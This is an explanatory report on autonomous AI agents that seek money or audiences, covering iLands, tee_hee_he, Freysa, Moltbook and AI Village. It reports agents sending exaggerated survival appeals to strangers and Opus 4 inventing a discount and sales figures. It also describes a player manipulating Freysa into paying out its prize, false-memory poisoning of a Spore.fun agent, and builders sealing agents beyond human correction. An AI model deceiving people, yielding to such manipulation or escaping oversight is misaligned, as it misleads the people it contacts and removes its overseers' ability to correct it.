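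This design would produce the appeals even if the model had no wish to survive. The software gives a model a character, a falling balance, a consequence if the balance reaches zero, a way to send email and the freedom to choose its next action. The model learned from human writing, in which people who are running out of money look for work, describe their hardship and ask for help. Yun's phrase "survival mechanic", which comes from game design, describes the set-up quite accurately.

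Thousands of agents with similar instructions will also tend to reach similar conclusions. An agent looking for someone likely to sympathise with a struggling AI will soon find Sebo, and so will dozens of others unless the software tracks whom agents have already contacted. After the complaints, Tang said the company was reviewing controls to prevent such repeated contact.

The emails exaggerated the emergency. At the average rate of spending, 26 days without an order would have cost Yun about $6, and $20 would have paid for another 87 days. When Tang made his statement, only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest.

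PawLogic chose the starting balance, the price of an action and what happens when a balance reaches zero, though Tang wrote that the company "didn't invent token scarcity", since computing costs money. He said the company was already covering much of that cost. By his figures, all the agents together used about $6,200 worth of computing a day. The company benefits even from agents that earn nothing, because it plans to use records of their decisions to train future models.

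OpenLife provides some evidence that instructions affect this kind of behaviour. OpenClaw's standard prompt tells an agent that it has no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April, Masumori and colleagues replaced that clause with a description of the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents' unprompted activity then rose steeply. The researchers made several other changes during the run, so they cannot say how much of the rise came from the new wording.

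PawLogic could run a cleaner test by giving half of a batch of new agents a balance that never falls and keeping everything else the same. If those agents stopped writing to strangers for money, the falling balance was the cause. If they continued, the cause would more likely be their characters, their instructions or the model's training.

### Who paid

The sums that agents received differ enormously depending on whether the money came from customers or from people trading tokens.

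| Agent | From customers | From other sources | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Nothing known | More than $182,600 in token-trading fees by March 2025 | Fees in March 2025; $150,000–$200,000 in DRB in May 2026, about 80% of it returned |
| Lobstar Wilde | Nothing known | $50,000 from Pash; donated tokens and trading fees | Tokens with a paper value of $442,000, through its own error |
| sami (OpenLife) | $5 for a book; possibly $50 for a bot | An allowance from the researchers | Nothing known |
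| Yun (iLands) | Nothing in 26 days | A starting balance of $3 to $10 | Nothing known |

A few iLands agents did better than Yun. The company reports that one licensed two songs for $100, another sold a novel to its first paying reader, and a third, Pip, got a paid commission from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. These are real sales, but the company picked these agents from tens of thousands to feature on its home page. Some buyers may also have been paying for the novelty of buying from an AI, as sami's buyers may have been. Repeat orders would be better evidence that the work was worth its price.

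Payments between agents can make such an economy look larger than it is. PawLogic's announcement describes agents that hired one another and pooled tokens to rescue those that had almost run out. If one agent pays another 1,000 tokens, the second can run for four more days and the first for four fewer. The group can keep running only if money comes in from outside.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for outside money on a much larger scale in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study of x402, the payment system that the Automaton uses. When an agent requests something from a website that charges, the site replies with a price, the agent signs a stablecoin payment, and an intermediary submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee. The researchers counted 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million in total, on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026.

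They then traced where the money came from and where it went. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% passed between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because the same source had funded them. A company may legitimately fund many agents from one account, so these links don't prove fraud, but payments between linked wallets are not evidence of outside customers.

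The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. The total of independent payments could be as high as $20.3 million, because they could not identify most of the other recipients. That upper limit may include payments by people and ordinary programs.

Most sellers earned almost nothing. The main catalogue of x402 services led to 811 distinct recipients on Base, of which 624 had ever received a payment. Half of those had made less than $4 in total, and only 249 had made $10 or more. The number of payments is a particularly poor measure of success, because the intermediaries cover the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments and leave the intermediaries with a bill of about $356,000.

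## Attempts to prove that no human was posting

Anyone who knows an account's password can post from it, and followers cannot tell those posts from the software's. An operator can promise not to interfere, but nobody can check whether the promise is kept. In *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the AI company Nous Research describes its own experiment and adds that people cannot forget a password on purpose, so even an honest operator can still use it. The company gives Truth Terminal as an example. Ayrey may have passed on the model's words faithfully, but he could not prove it.

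In October 2024, people from Nous Research and Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, tried to remove the need to trust a promise that no human was posting. They gave an X account called tee_hee_he to a program that changed the password to one no person had seen.

### How the program locked out its makers

The program ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The machine's owner can switch the machine off but cannot read the program's memory or alter the program while it runs. Phones use such hardware to protect fingerprint and face checks, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

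The makers first gave the program the passwords to an ordinary email account and to the X account. It checked that the email account had no recovery options and set a new random password for it. Then it logged in to X through a browser it controlled, changed the X password, and linked the X account to the email address. It also removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other device.

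Each of these steps removed a way for a person to regain access to the account. Someone who can't open the mailbox can't use a "forgotten password" message, but a laptop that was still logged in might have kept working after the password changed. The account's wallet was simpler to secure because the program generated the secret key inside the sealed hardware and never sent it out.

Phala, which supplied the software framework, reports in *Truth of AI Agent* that the account went live on 29 October at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time. It posted every thirty minutes. After seven days, or about 336 posts, the program was due to print the passwords in a log so that its makers could recover the account.

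### How an outsider checks the program

Followers still needed a reason to believe that the makers were running this program and not a doctored copy that sent the makers the password. Remote attestation lets a chip give outsiders evidence of which software it is running.

It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. As the machine starts, the chip records the software in registers. For the register that covers the application, the rule is:

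new value = H(old value, m)

Here m is the hash of the next piece of software, and H is the hash function applied to the two numbers joined together. The register starts at zero. Because each value depends on everything before it, nobody can load an extra program and then erase it from the record.

The chip then signs the registers with its own key, and a chain of certificates links that key to Intel, the manufacturer. The signed certificate can include a short message from the program, which for tee_hee_he was the account's name. The program requested the certificate only after changing the password. The certificate therefore connects a particular program to a particular X account.

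An outsider has to make the remaining checks. Phala demonstrates the first by taking three published hashes, applying the rule three times and getting the value in tee_hee_he's certificate. The outsider must then download the published software, confirm that its hashes match, and read the code to check for a back door.

In some systems, the outsider also sends the chip a random number to include in the certificate. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the number prevents an operator from presenting an old certificate as new. The certificate for tee_hee_he dates from the takeover. To believe that the program wrote a post five days later, a follower had to infer that the password had never left the sealed hardware since then.

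Phala acknowledged gaps in the check. Rebuilding the operating system from its source code did not yet produce an exact copy of the running version, so an outsider could not fully confirm that the two matched. The makers also could not publish the program's configuration file, because it contained secret access codes. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the file named the published program without revealing the other settings. An outsider would have to work out from the code how much those settings could change.

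### What the certificate covered

| Control step | Who or what controlled it | What the certificate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Setting its character | The makers, before launch | Nobody replaced the program during the week |
| Choosing what it reads | The program, from material that other people wrote | Software made the selection; the writers remain unknown |
| Drafting | A language model outside the sealed hardware | Nothing |
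| Picking among drafts | The program | No person picked |
| Publishing | The program | No person posted or held back individual posts |
| Holding the money | The program | No person had the key |
| Deciding how to spend it | The program, using the model's output | No person could sign a payment |

The proof did not cover the drafting of posts, even though the model was a large part of the system. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to companies that run language models. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the models faithfully. In principle, someone at one of those companies could have typed an answer, and the certificate would have looked the same. Nobody has suggested that this happened, and a stranger at OpenRouter had little reason to do it. The makers could not type a post or veto one after reading it, provided the hardware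 was sound and the published code had no back door.

A certificate also doesn't show whether a program is intelligent or has aims of its own. If the makers had published a program that posted 336 jokes from a list they had written in advance, the chip would have certified that too, and the regular half-hour timing would not have revealed the difference.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes between proving that a computer ran a program correctly and proving where the program's data came from. Neither proves that the data is true. A sealed program may confirm that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, tee_hee_he could get genuine replies from X with no way to verify who had written them. Its makers could therefore have used other accounts to steer it all week without touching the sealed hardware.

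Outsiders could also stop it. X could suspend the account, and the makers could unplug the single machine on which it ran.

A stranger created a coin called TEE on Ethereum 34 minutes after the makers announced the account. Its nominal value reached $45 million, although the time Phala gives for this must be wrong because it is before the account's launch. Nous Research wrote that the experiment had no connection with any token, and Phala argues that the certificate makes this easy to verify. The certificate can help show that tee_hee_he's program did not create the coin, but no certificate for the program could show whether the makers had created one from another wallet. Their denial may well be true, but buyers had to trust it without proof.

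### Freysa and the prize money

Sealing a program protects it from its operator, but the people it talks to can still manipulate it. From 22 November 2024, anyone could pay to message Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a pot of cryptocurrency, and try to persuade it to hand over the money. Its instructions included a rule never to do so, which "cannot change under any circumstances", according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*.

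The price of a message rose during the game. After 482 attempts by 195 people, a player won by misleading the model about what its payment function did. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the prize as $47,316.05 and the final price as $449.22. The programmer Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* gives about $45,000 and $444.36, probably because he converted the cryptocurrency at a different rate.

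The players needed to get past Freysa only once. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts has a 91% chance of failing at least once in 482 independent attempts (1 − 0.995^482). The real players could do better than independent guesses because the instructions and source code were public. This also makes the result more informative, since the players were not just guessing at a hidden rule.

The project has published software, 0xfreysa's *nitriding-agent*, for running an agent in Amazon's version of the sealed hardware. Amazon signs the program's hash, and the agent generates a key that nobody else can use. Publishing this software doesn't show that the prize game ran on such hardware. If it had, the player would still have won, because the chip would have carried out the model's payment instruction.

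### Why builders want agents that nobody can stop

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience of such agents, mostly developers and company founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum.

The main motive was distrust of people. One interviewee said traders trust an agent with its own key because "it won't be dumped", meaning no human operator can suddenly sell its tokens. Others wanted agents that no company could censor, or that would carry out a group's decisions even when nobody was awake to sign a payment.

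The fear that founders will dump their tokens is reasonable, as the accusations against Zerebro's founders show. But sealing the agent's key protects only the tokens in the agent's wallet. A founder who holds 15% of the supply in another wallet can still sell it at any time.

Builders who remove human control also lose the ability to correct mistakes. One interviewee described an attack on Spore.fun, an experiment in which sealed agents issue tokens and produce new agents. People filled an agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it formed a false memory of owning the token. An operator of an ordinary account could delete that memory or switch the agent off. A sealed agent may keep acting on it unless the makers keep an off switch, in which case buyers have to trust whoever controls the switch.

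Some compromises are possible. On Spore.fun, the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This rule needs no human judge, but it would let a harmful agent keep running if its token was popular. Another interviewee suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. That would restore some human control, though followers could at least know in advance who the counselors were and when they could use the veto.

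Hu and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes diffuse when an agent has no clear controller. An injured person might blame the developer, the owners of the computers, the holders of the agent's token or nobody. But one developer said of an agent whose token a stranger had launched, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". Most agents still depend on people to keep them running, and another interviewee expected them to collapse if someone cut off their data or access to a model. It would not have been very hard to decide whom to hold responsible for tee_hee_he, because its makers were named and it could be unplugged.

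*Sovereign Agents* (2026) treats independence as a spectrum that depends on "infrastructural hardness", roughly how well the underlying systems resist interference. A spectrum fits tee_hee_he better than its makers' claim that an agent without a certificate is "a sophisticated puppet", because the account was independent of them at some control steps for a week.

The interviews are better evidence of what builders want than of what their agents can do. Many participants came through personal referrals, and the study did not survey ordinary followers or buyers. The study also describes Truth Terminal as independently managing its X account and wallet, which contradicts Ayrey's statements.

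### When someone can open the machine

The certificate can be trusted only if the chip that signs it is secure. Phala wrote that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with tee_hee_he. Researchers have since shown that someone with physical access can defeat this kind of protection, including on Intel TDX, the type of hardware the account used. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD do not intend their products to prevent such attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) describes the same exclusion.

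An attacker who obtains the signing key can produce a valid certificate for a program that is not sealed at all. The operator of a supposedly independent account is often the person with the best access to the machine and the strongest reason to fake that independence. Nobody has reported that tee_hee_he's makers forged a certificate, but the certificate alone can no longer rule it out.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that a certificate identifies the software but not its location, so it looks the same whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a garage. It proposes that the data centre's owner sign a statement that the machine is theirs. Flashbots has added support for checking this on Google's cloud service. Followers would then have to trust Google as well as Intel, but Google has much less to gain from faking a joke account than the account's operator does.

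### Why so few accounts use it

None of the widely followed accounts in the earlier sections is known to publish a proof of this kind. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises agents that come with proofs, including an AI cartoonist called Sovra, but gives no audience figures. It also describes Sovra as improving itself with help from human contributors.

A shared system for checking agents has also been slow to develop. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and related blockchains, has separate registers for identity, reputation and validation. The validation register could record proofs from sealed hardware, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no confirmed version of that register in use on a main network during the period studied. Many of the registered identities led nowhere, and 53% of those on Ethereum had no link to a description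 of the agent.

Operators have practical reasons not to seal their accounts. Ayrey filtered racist drafts and apparently replaced Truth Terminal's model after launch. On a sealed account, he would have had to build the filter in beforehand, and replacing the model might have required a new program and a new certificate. A live character such as Neuro-sama would lose some of its appeal if Vedal could not interrupt it.

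Buyers have not insisted on proof either. GOAT passed $1 billion although Ayrey had already said the account's posts were supervised, and TEE reached $45 million with no established link to the account that inspired it. Few followers could audit an operating system even if an operator offered them the code.

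## Moltbook: measuring human influence across many AI accounts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with topic forums called submolts where agents post, comment and vote. People can read the site, but its rules allow only agents to post.

Very few AI-run accounts publish a hardware proof that no human is posting, so outsiders usually must look for signs of human involvement in the posts and their timing. On Moltbook, researchers could do this for thousands of accounts at once.

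Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with an agent he named Clawd Clawderberg, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Five days after he began, the site listed 1.5 million agents as users.

### How an agent joined

Willison describes Moltbook's skill file, a page of instructions that owners pointed their agents to, with commands for registering an account, reading posts, commenting and creating forums. A registering agent received an API key, a password for software. It then sent its owner a link, and the owner activated the account by posting a verification message on X, according to a copy of the file on ClawHub. This tied the agent to an X account but did not check that an AI would write the posts.

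Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind Lobstar Wilde. At each scheduled wake-up, OpenClaw has the agent read a to-do list called HEARTBEAT.md. In its skill file, Moltbook told agents to add an entry to this list to download and follow Moltbook's current instructions if at least four hours had passed since their last visit. A later version shortened the interval to 30 minutes. At each visit, the agent read some posts and decided whether to write anything. Because agents downloaded the instructions again each time, Moltbook's staff could change what thousands of them did without asking their owners.

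Owners could influence posts in several ways. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules. An owner could also message the agent at any time and tell it what to post, or use the agent's key to publish their own text. The site also gave agents suggestions, such as "share something you helped your human with today".

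### The exposed database

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site lacked a basic access rule, and Schlicht had said that AI wrote all of its code. The database contained 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. A short program could have registered millions more.

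Most of the 1.5 million registered agents wrote nothing. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) counted 55,932 accounts, less than 4%, that had written something by 10 February, although Li collected only some of the comments.

The database also held every agent's key, so a stranger could post as any of them. Wiz's researchers edited an existing post to prove they could. They concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio supports the word "fleets", but it is weak evidence of who wrote the posts. Someone with 88 active agents would have struggled to write for all of them by hand.

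Moltbook's team closed the holes within hours of Wiz's first message. The site also went offline for about two days, and its operators cancelled all the keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), and a Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents. The site kept running after the sale. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses an archive of 3.1 million posts that extends to 6 May, and Lewis's *Autoreflection* (2026) found the site still online in July.

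### What posting times can reveal

Li's study tries to separate agents that ran on their own from agents that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which makes the intervals less regular.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Two invented agents that each post six times, on average four hours apart, can score very differently:

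| | Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Agent B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

Four of Agent B's gaps differ from the mean by 3 hours, and one differs by 12 hours. The squares of these differences are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 144, which average 36, so the standard deviation is 6 hours. Dividing that by the mean gap of 4 hours gives 1.5. Agent B's owner may have played with it for an evening and come back the next day.

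Li calculated the coefficient for every account with at least five posts. Li excluded comments because an agent may reply immediately when another user mentions it.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The percentages cover only 9,838 accounts. The other 46,094, or 82%, had posted fewer than five times. Li therefore found signs of human influence in most of the busier accounts but only about a tenth of all accounts.

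An agent that runs without human intervention can easily fall outside the autonomous category. If it visits every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits scores about 0.71, which Li counts as unclear. To score below 0.5 and count as autonomous, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

Interruptions raise the score further. An account with five posts has only four gaps between them, and if three are 4 hours and one is 28 hours, it scores 1.04 and counts as human-influenced. A laptop being off for a day could cause this. Lewis lists other possible causes, including owners running out of credit and limits on how often an agent may post. She concludes that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person.

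Li's method can also err in the other direction, by classing an agent as autonomous when a person decided the purpose of every post. For example, an owner could write "promote my coin at every visit" on the first day and never touch the agent again. The method would class the agent as autonomous because its timing would be perfectly regular.

Li checked the timing method against other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the measures capture different kinds of influence. That may be so, but neither sign confirms the timing method, and Li had no set of accounts with known operators to check it against.

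### The shutdown and restart

Li mainly used the shutdown for confirmation, treating it as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects some groups differently from others. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart on 3 February, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts with people behind them came back first.

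The shutdown may have produced this result. An agent that posted every four hours but was locked out for 44 hours might have twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, giving it a coefficient of 1.44, well inside the human-influenced range. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, many accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown would look irregular whoever ran them. Accounts that joined after the restart would have no such gap.

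The figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. Between 7 and 10 February, when the site was running normally, 39.3% of the accounts Li could classify looked autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. But shorter periods contain fewer interruptions of any kind, so the shutdown may not explain the whole difference.

Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. In one, human-influenced accounts returned first. In the other, scheduled agents resumed posting before their owners re-engaged, because they didn't need to be reconnected. But the operators had cancelled every agent's key, so no agent could return without its owner's help. A quick return is a sign of an attentive owner, whether or not that owner was choosing the posts.

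Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44. Moving the start from 31 January to 1 February, the date in the introduction, would give 44 hours. But Lewis quotes a post from 2 February, and Li counts 101 comments from a group of spam accounts that day, so posting cannot have stopped completely.

Li finished the study in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis, and warns that errors may remain. The code is public, so other researchers could repeat the calculation without the shutdown gap. Until somebody does, the natural experiment adds little support to the 54.8% figure.

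### Where the famous posts came from

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discover consciousness, start a religion or turn against humanity. Li searched for keywords for six such themes, identified the first account to use each one, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share before and after | Li's verdict |
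|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
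| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with an account that had clearly regular timing. Li also treats the declines after the restart as evidence that people had been sustaining the themes. But "my human", a phrase Li attributes to the site's own suggestions, also fell almost fourfold. A theme can therefore become rarer even if people prompt as much as before.

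The first match for consciousness was a 28 January post about "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks its sophistication suggests careful human writing. This is a poor argument, because language models readily produce such comparisons. The description matches a post by an agent called Dominus, whose comments Lewis examined. The same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software must have posted those comments, although Dominus's owner could still have suggested the subject of the earlier post.

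More direct evidence, which does not depend on the timing method, makes a stronger case that people staged some of the most famous posts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post calling for private spaces where humans could not watch. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found a person pretending to be a bot had written it. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

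Timing was much better at exposing coordinated spam. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. These made up 32% of the comments Li collected from the site's first days. When two of the four accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. 10a Labs found two other campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Only software can post that fast, but the campaigns probably served somebody's purpose, so fast or regular posting is not evidence that an agent is pursuing its own aims.

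### Attention and influence among the agents

The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). Upvotes were even more concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) offers two explanations. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to popular accounts. The site also displays vote counts and trending posts, so a popular post attracts more votes. Agents respond to these signals so quickly that a hierarchy can form in days instead of months.

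Cheating may also have contributed, because anyone could create unlimited agents and, for a time, alter the database. One agent in Wiz's report, KingMolt, had a reputation score of 502,223 and only 18 followers.

Li found that when one agent had commented on another's posts, the second had also commented on the first's in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20–30% in typical human social networks. Reddit is a fairer comparison, since people there also comment on strangers' posts without expecting anything back. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) still found substantially more mutual exchange on Reddit than on Moltbook.

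Researchers disagree about how much the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' posts changed only modestly over time, that votes did not steer them, and that no account became a lasting centre of influence. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites research in which agents shifted their content towards whatever received upvotes. The software gives reason to expect small changes, because an agent's character file stays the same unless somebody edits it, and an idea lasts only if the agent saves it or meets it again.

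Lewis traced one idea that did spread. On 29 January AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, wrote about *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to check a reported saying of the Prophet. Another agent, eudaemon_0, adopted the term for a way of checking who had written and inspected a piece of software. By 8 February, other agents had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments, of which 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon. The word appeared in about 0.2% of everything in Lewis's data, so it could spread this far even if the average agent hardly changed.

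None of these studies measures whether AI-run accounts can win over people. Votes on Moltbook normally came from other agents, which visited because they were following an instruction in a file. People mostly watched from outside and shared screenshots.

### Were the agents puppets?

Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's judgement that even the posts bots had written were "more puppetry than autonomy". People had created the accounts and told the bots how to behave. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, went further in the same article, saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", from set-up to publishing.

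Greyling is largely right about the set-up. 10a Labs likewise describes the agents as closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors. The agent eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about security and trust between agents, and its owner was using it to develop a security tool for agents.

Greyling's claim is much less convincing for publishing. In eleven days eudaemon_0 produced 6,224 comments, and 19% of them came less than a second after the one before, too quickly for anyone to have approved them individually. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) also ran its own Moltbook agents, which all followed the same routine. Each completed about 400 sessions in a week, though the researchers had to restart some by hand after technical failures.

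Such timing rules out a person typing each comment, but Lewis overstates the case when she writes that it rules out human puppeteering. An owner could still tell an agent to argue for a product under forty different posts and let it write the arguments.

10a Labs offers the best reply to the puppetry view, calling the arrangement "delegated agency". An owner writes the instructions, but the agent then reacts to other agents' posts and to whatever the site's ranking shows it, which can have results "that no single human directly controls". The spread of *isnād* is a good example. AI-Noon wrote about Islamic scholarship because its instructions included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders, and eudaemon_0 was interested in checking software because of its work. Neither set of instructions explains why thousands of posts by other agents then used the word, and nothing in Lewis's account suggests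 that either owner planned it.

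## Trials in which AI agents had to raise money or win an audience

On Moltbook, researchers had to infer from posts and their timing whether people were steering the agents. In a trial, the organisers write the instructions and keep the logs, so they can count how often people helped. They also know about the agents that fail, not only the famous ones.

In the AI Village, several language models each control a computer with internet access and share a group chat. AI Digest runs the Village, sets the models a goal and streams what they do. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed giving 100 agents a computer and a goal each, but AI Digest started with four agents and one goal. AI Village has since opened more than a year of the logs to researchers. Claude models wrote most of the published summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes.

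### Two fundraisers

In April 2025, AI Digest asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. The agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, during which staff replaced three of them with newer models. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, which together came to about $8 per agent per hour.

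Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, sent out a press release and ran an X account that gained hundreds of followers. It also drafted a thank-you email to donors but made up the address, and a person had to point out the mistake. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself, and nobody could work out why.

Viewers could write in the chat, where some helped the agents and others talked them into watching cat videos. People following the agents' progress were also the main source of donations, according to *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026). Much of the money therefore came from existing viewers rather than strangers the agents had won over.

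AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with newer models and a similar number of hours, this time for Doctors Without Borders, and the agents raised 74% less than in the first fundraiser.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Followers on X | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10, for GPT-5.4 |
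| Who could write in the chat | Agents and viewers | Agents only |

The 2026 agents were better at using computers and produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. Tekofsky mainly blames a loss of human interest, since viewers could no longer take part and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer new. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) explained that the agents also had to follow a rule against sending people unsolicited messages. At that point 12 donors had given $320, an average of about $27.

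Some of the failure was the agents' own. They did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents, which had no money to give. On one of these, a blogging platform called ClawPrint, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agents also thought for a while that they had already beaten the 2025 total. They had taken it to be $232, a figure from one agent's page, according to gemini-3-1-pro, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*

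The drop is not evidence that newer models are worse at raising money, because so much else changed between the two years. Rerunning Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the 2026 rules would have shown how much of the drop came from the rules and the fading novelty.

### Selling merchandise

In late June 2025 Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro began a three-week contest to make the most profit from an online shop. Opus 4 won with $126 from 24 orders, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with $68 and o3 with $39, according to AI Digest. *Create your own merch store*, another AI Digest summary, lists 40 orders for Opus 4 and none for o3. It also reports that Gemini never managed to list a product, although Gemini's own account is titled *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The ranking is probably right, but the exact figures would need checking against the shops'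 records.

People helped the agents get past website checks meant to block bots. Viewers solved CAPTCHAs, and a staff member supplied his details for identity checks. Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to get past a "Create store" button until a viewer noticed that its shop's name was too long. Other viewers announced that sales of squirrel merchandise had risen 225%, and two of the agents switched to squirrel designs.

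Opus 4 promoted its shop in more than 25 articles on a free publishing site. One explained why 47% of orders arrived between 5:42 and 7:51 in the evening, which is too precise a claim for a shop with a few dozen orders. Others advertised a 38.5% discount. When o3 tried the checkout, it found no such discount and published an article saying so. Opus 4 then used that article to promote the shop.

AI Digest had told the agents to make a profit but had not told them to invent discounts. Language models also make things up when nothing is at stake, and there was no second Opus 4 running the same shop without a contest for comparison. The episode therefore can't show whether competition caused the false claims.

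### Twenty-two goals at once

From 6 July to 6 November 2026, AI Digest gave each agent its own goal, starting with 22 agents, with more joining later. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* lists that model's goal as maximising profit from its own merchandise shop. Fable 5 made its first sale within 90 minutes, according to AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*, whereas Opus 4 had needed about five hours of running time in 2025. Newer models are faster at setting up a shop, but one curious viewer is enough for a first sale, so total profit would be a better measure of whether they are better at finding customers.

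Gemini 3.1 Pro had to gain followers. It reached about 145 on X before its account was suspended, and in October AI Digest moved it to a smaller site, delve.town. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that the agent had 63 followers there by 5 November, after 501 posts. It was following 57 accounts, so some of the 63 may have followed it back. On 3 November, staff had told it to stop posting on X and contacting people because its messages had become repetitive.

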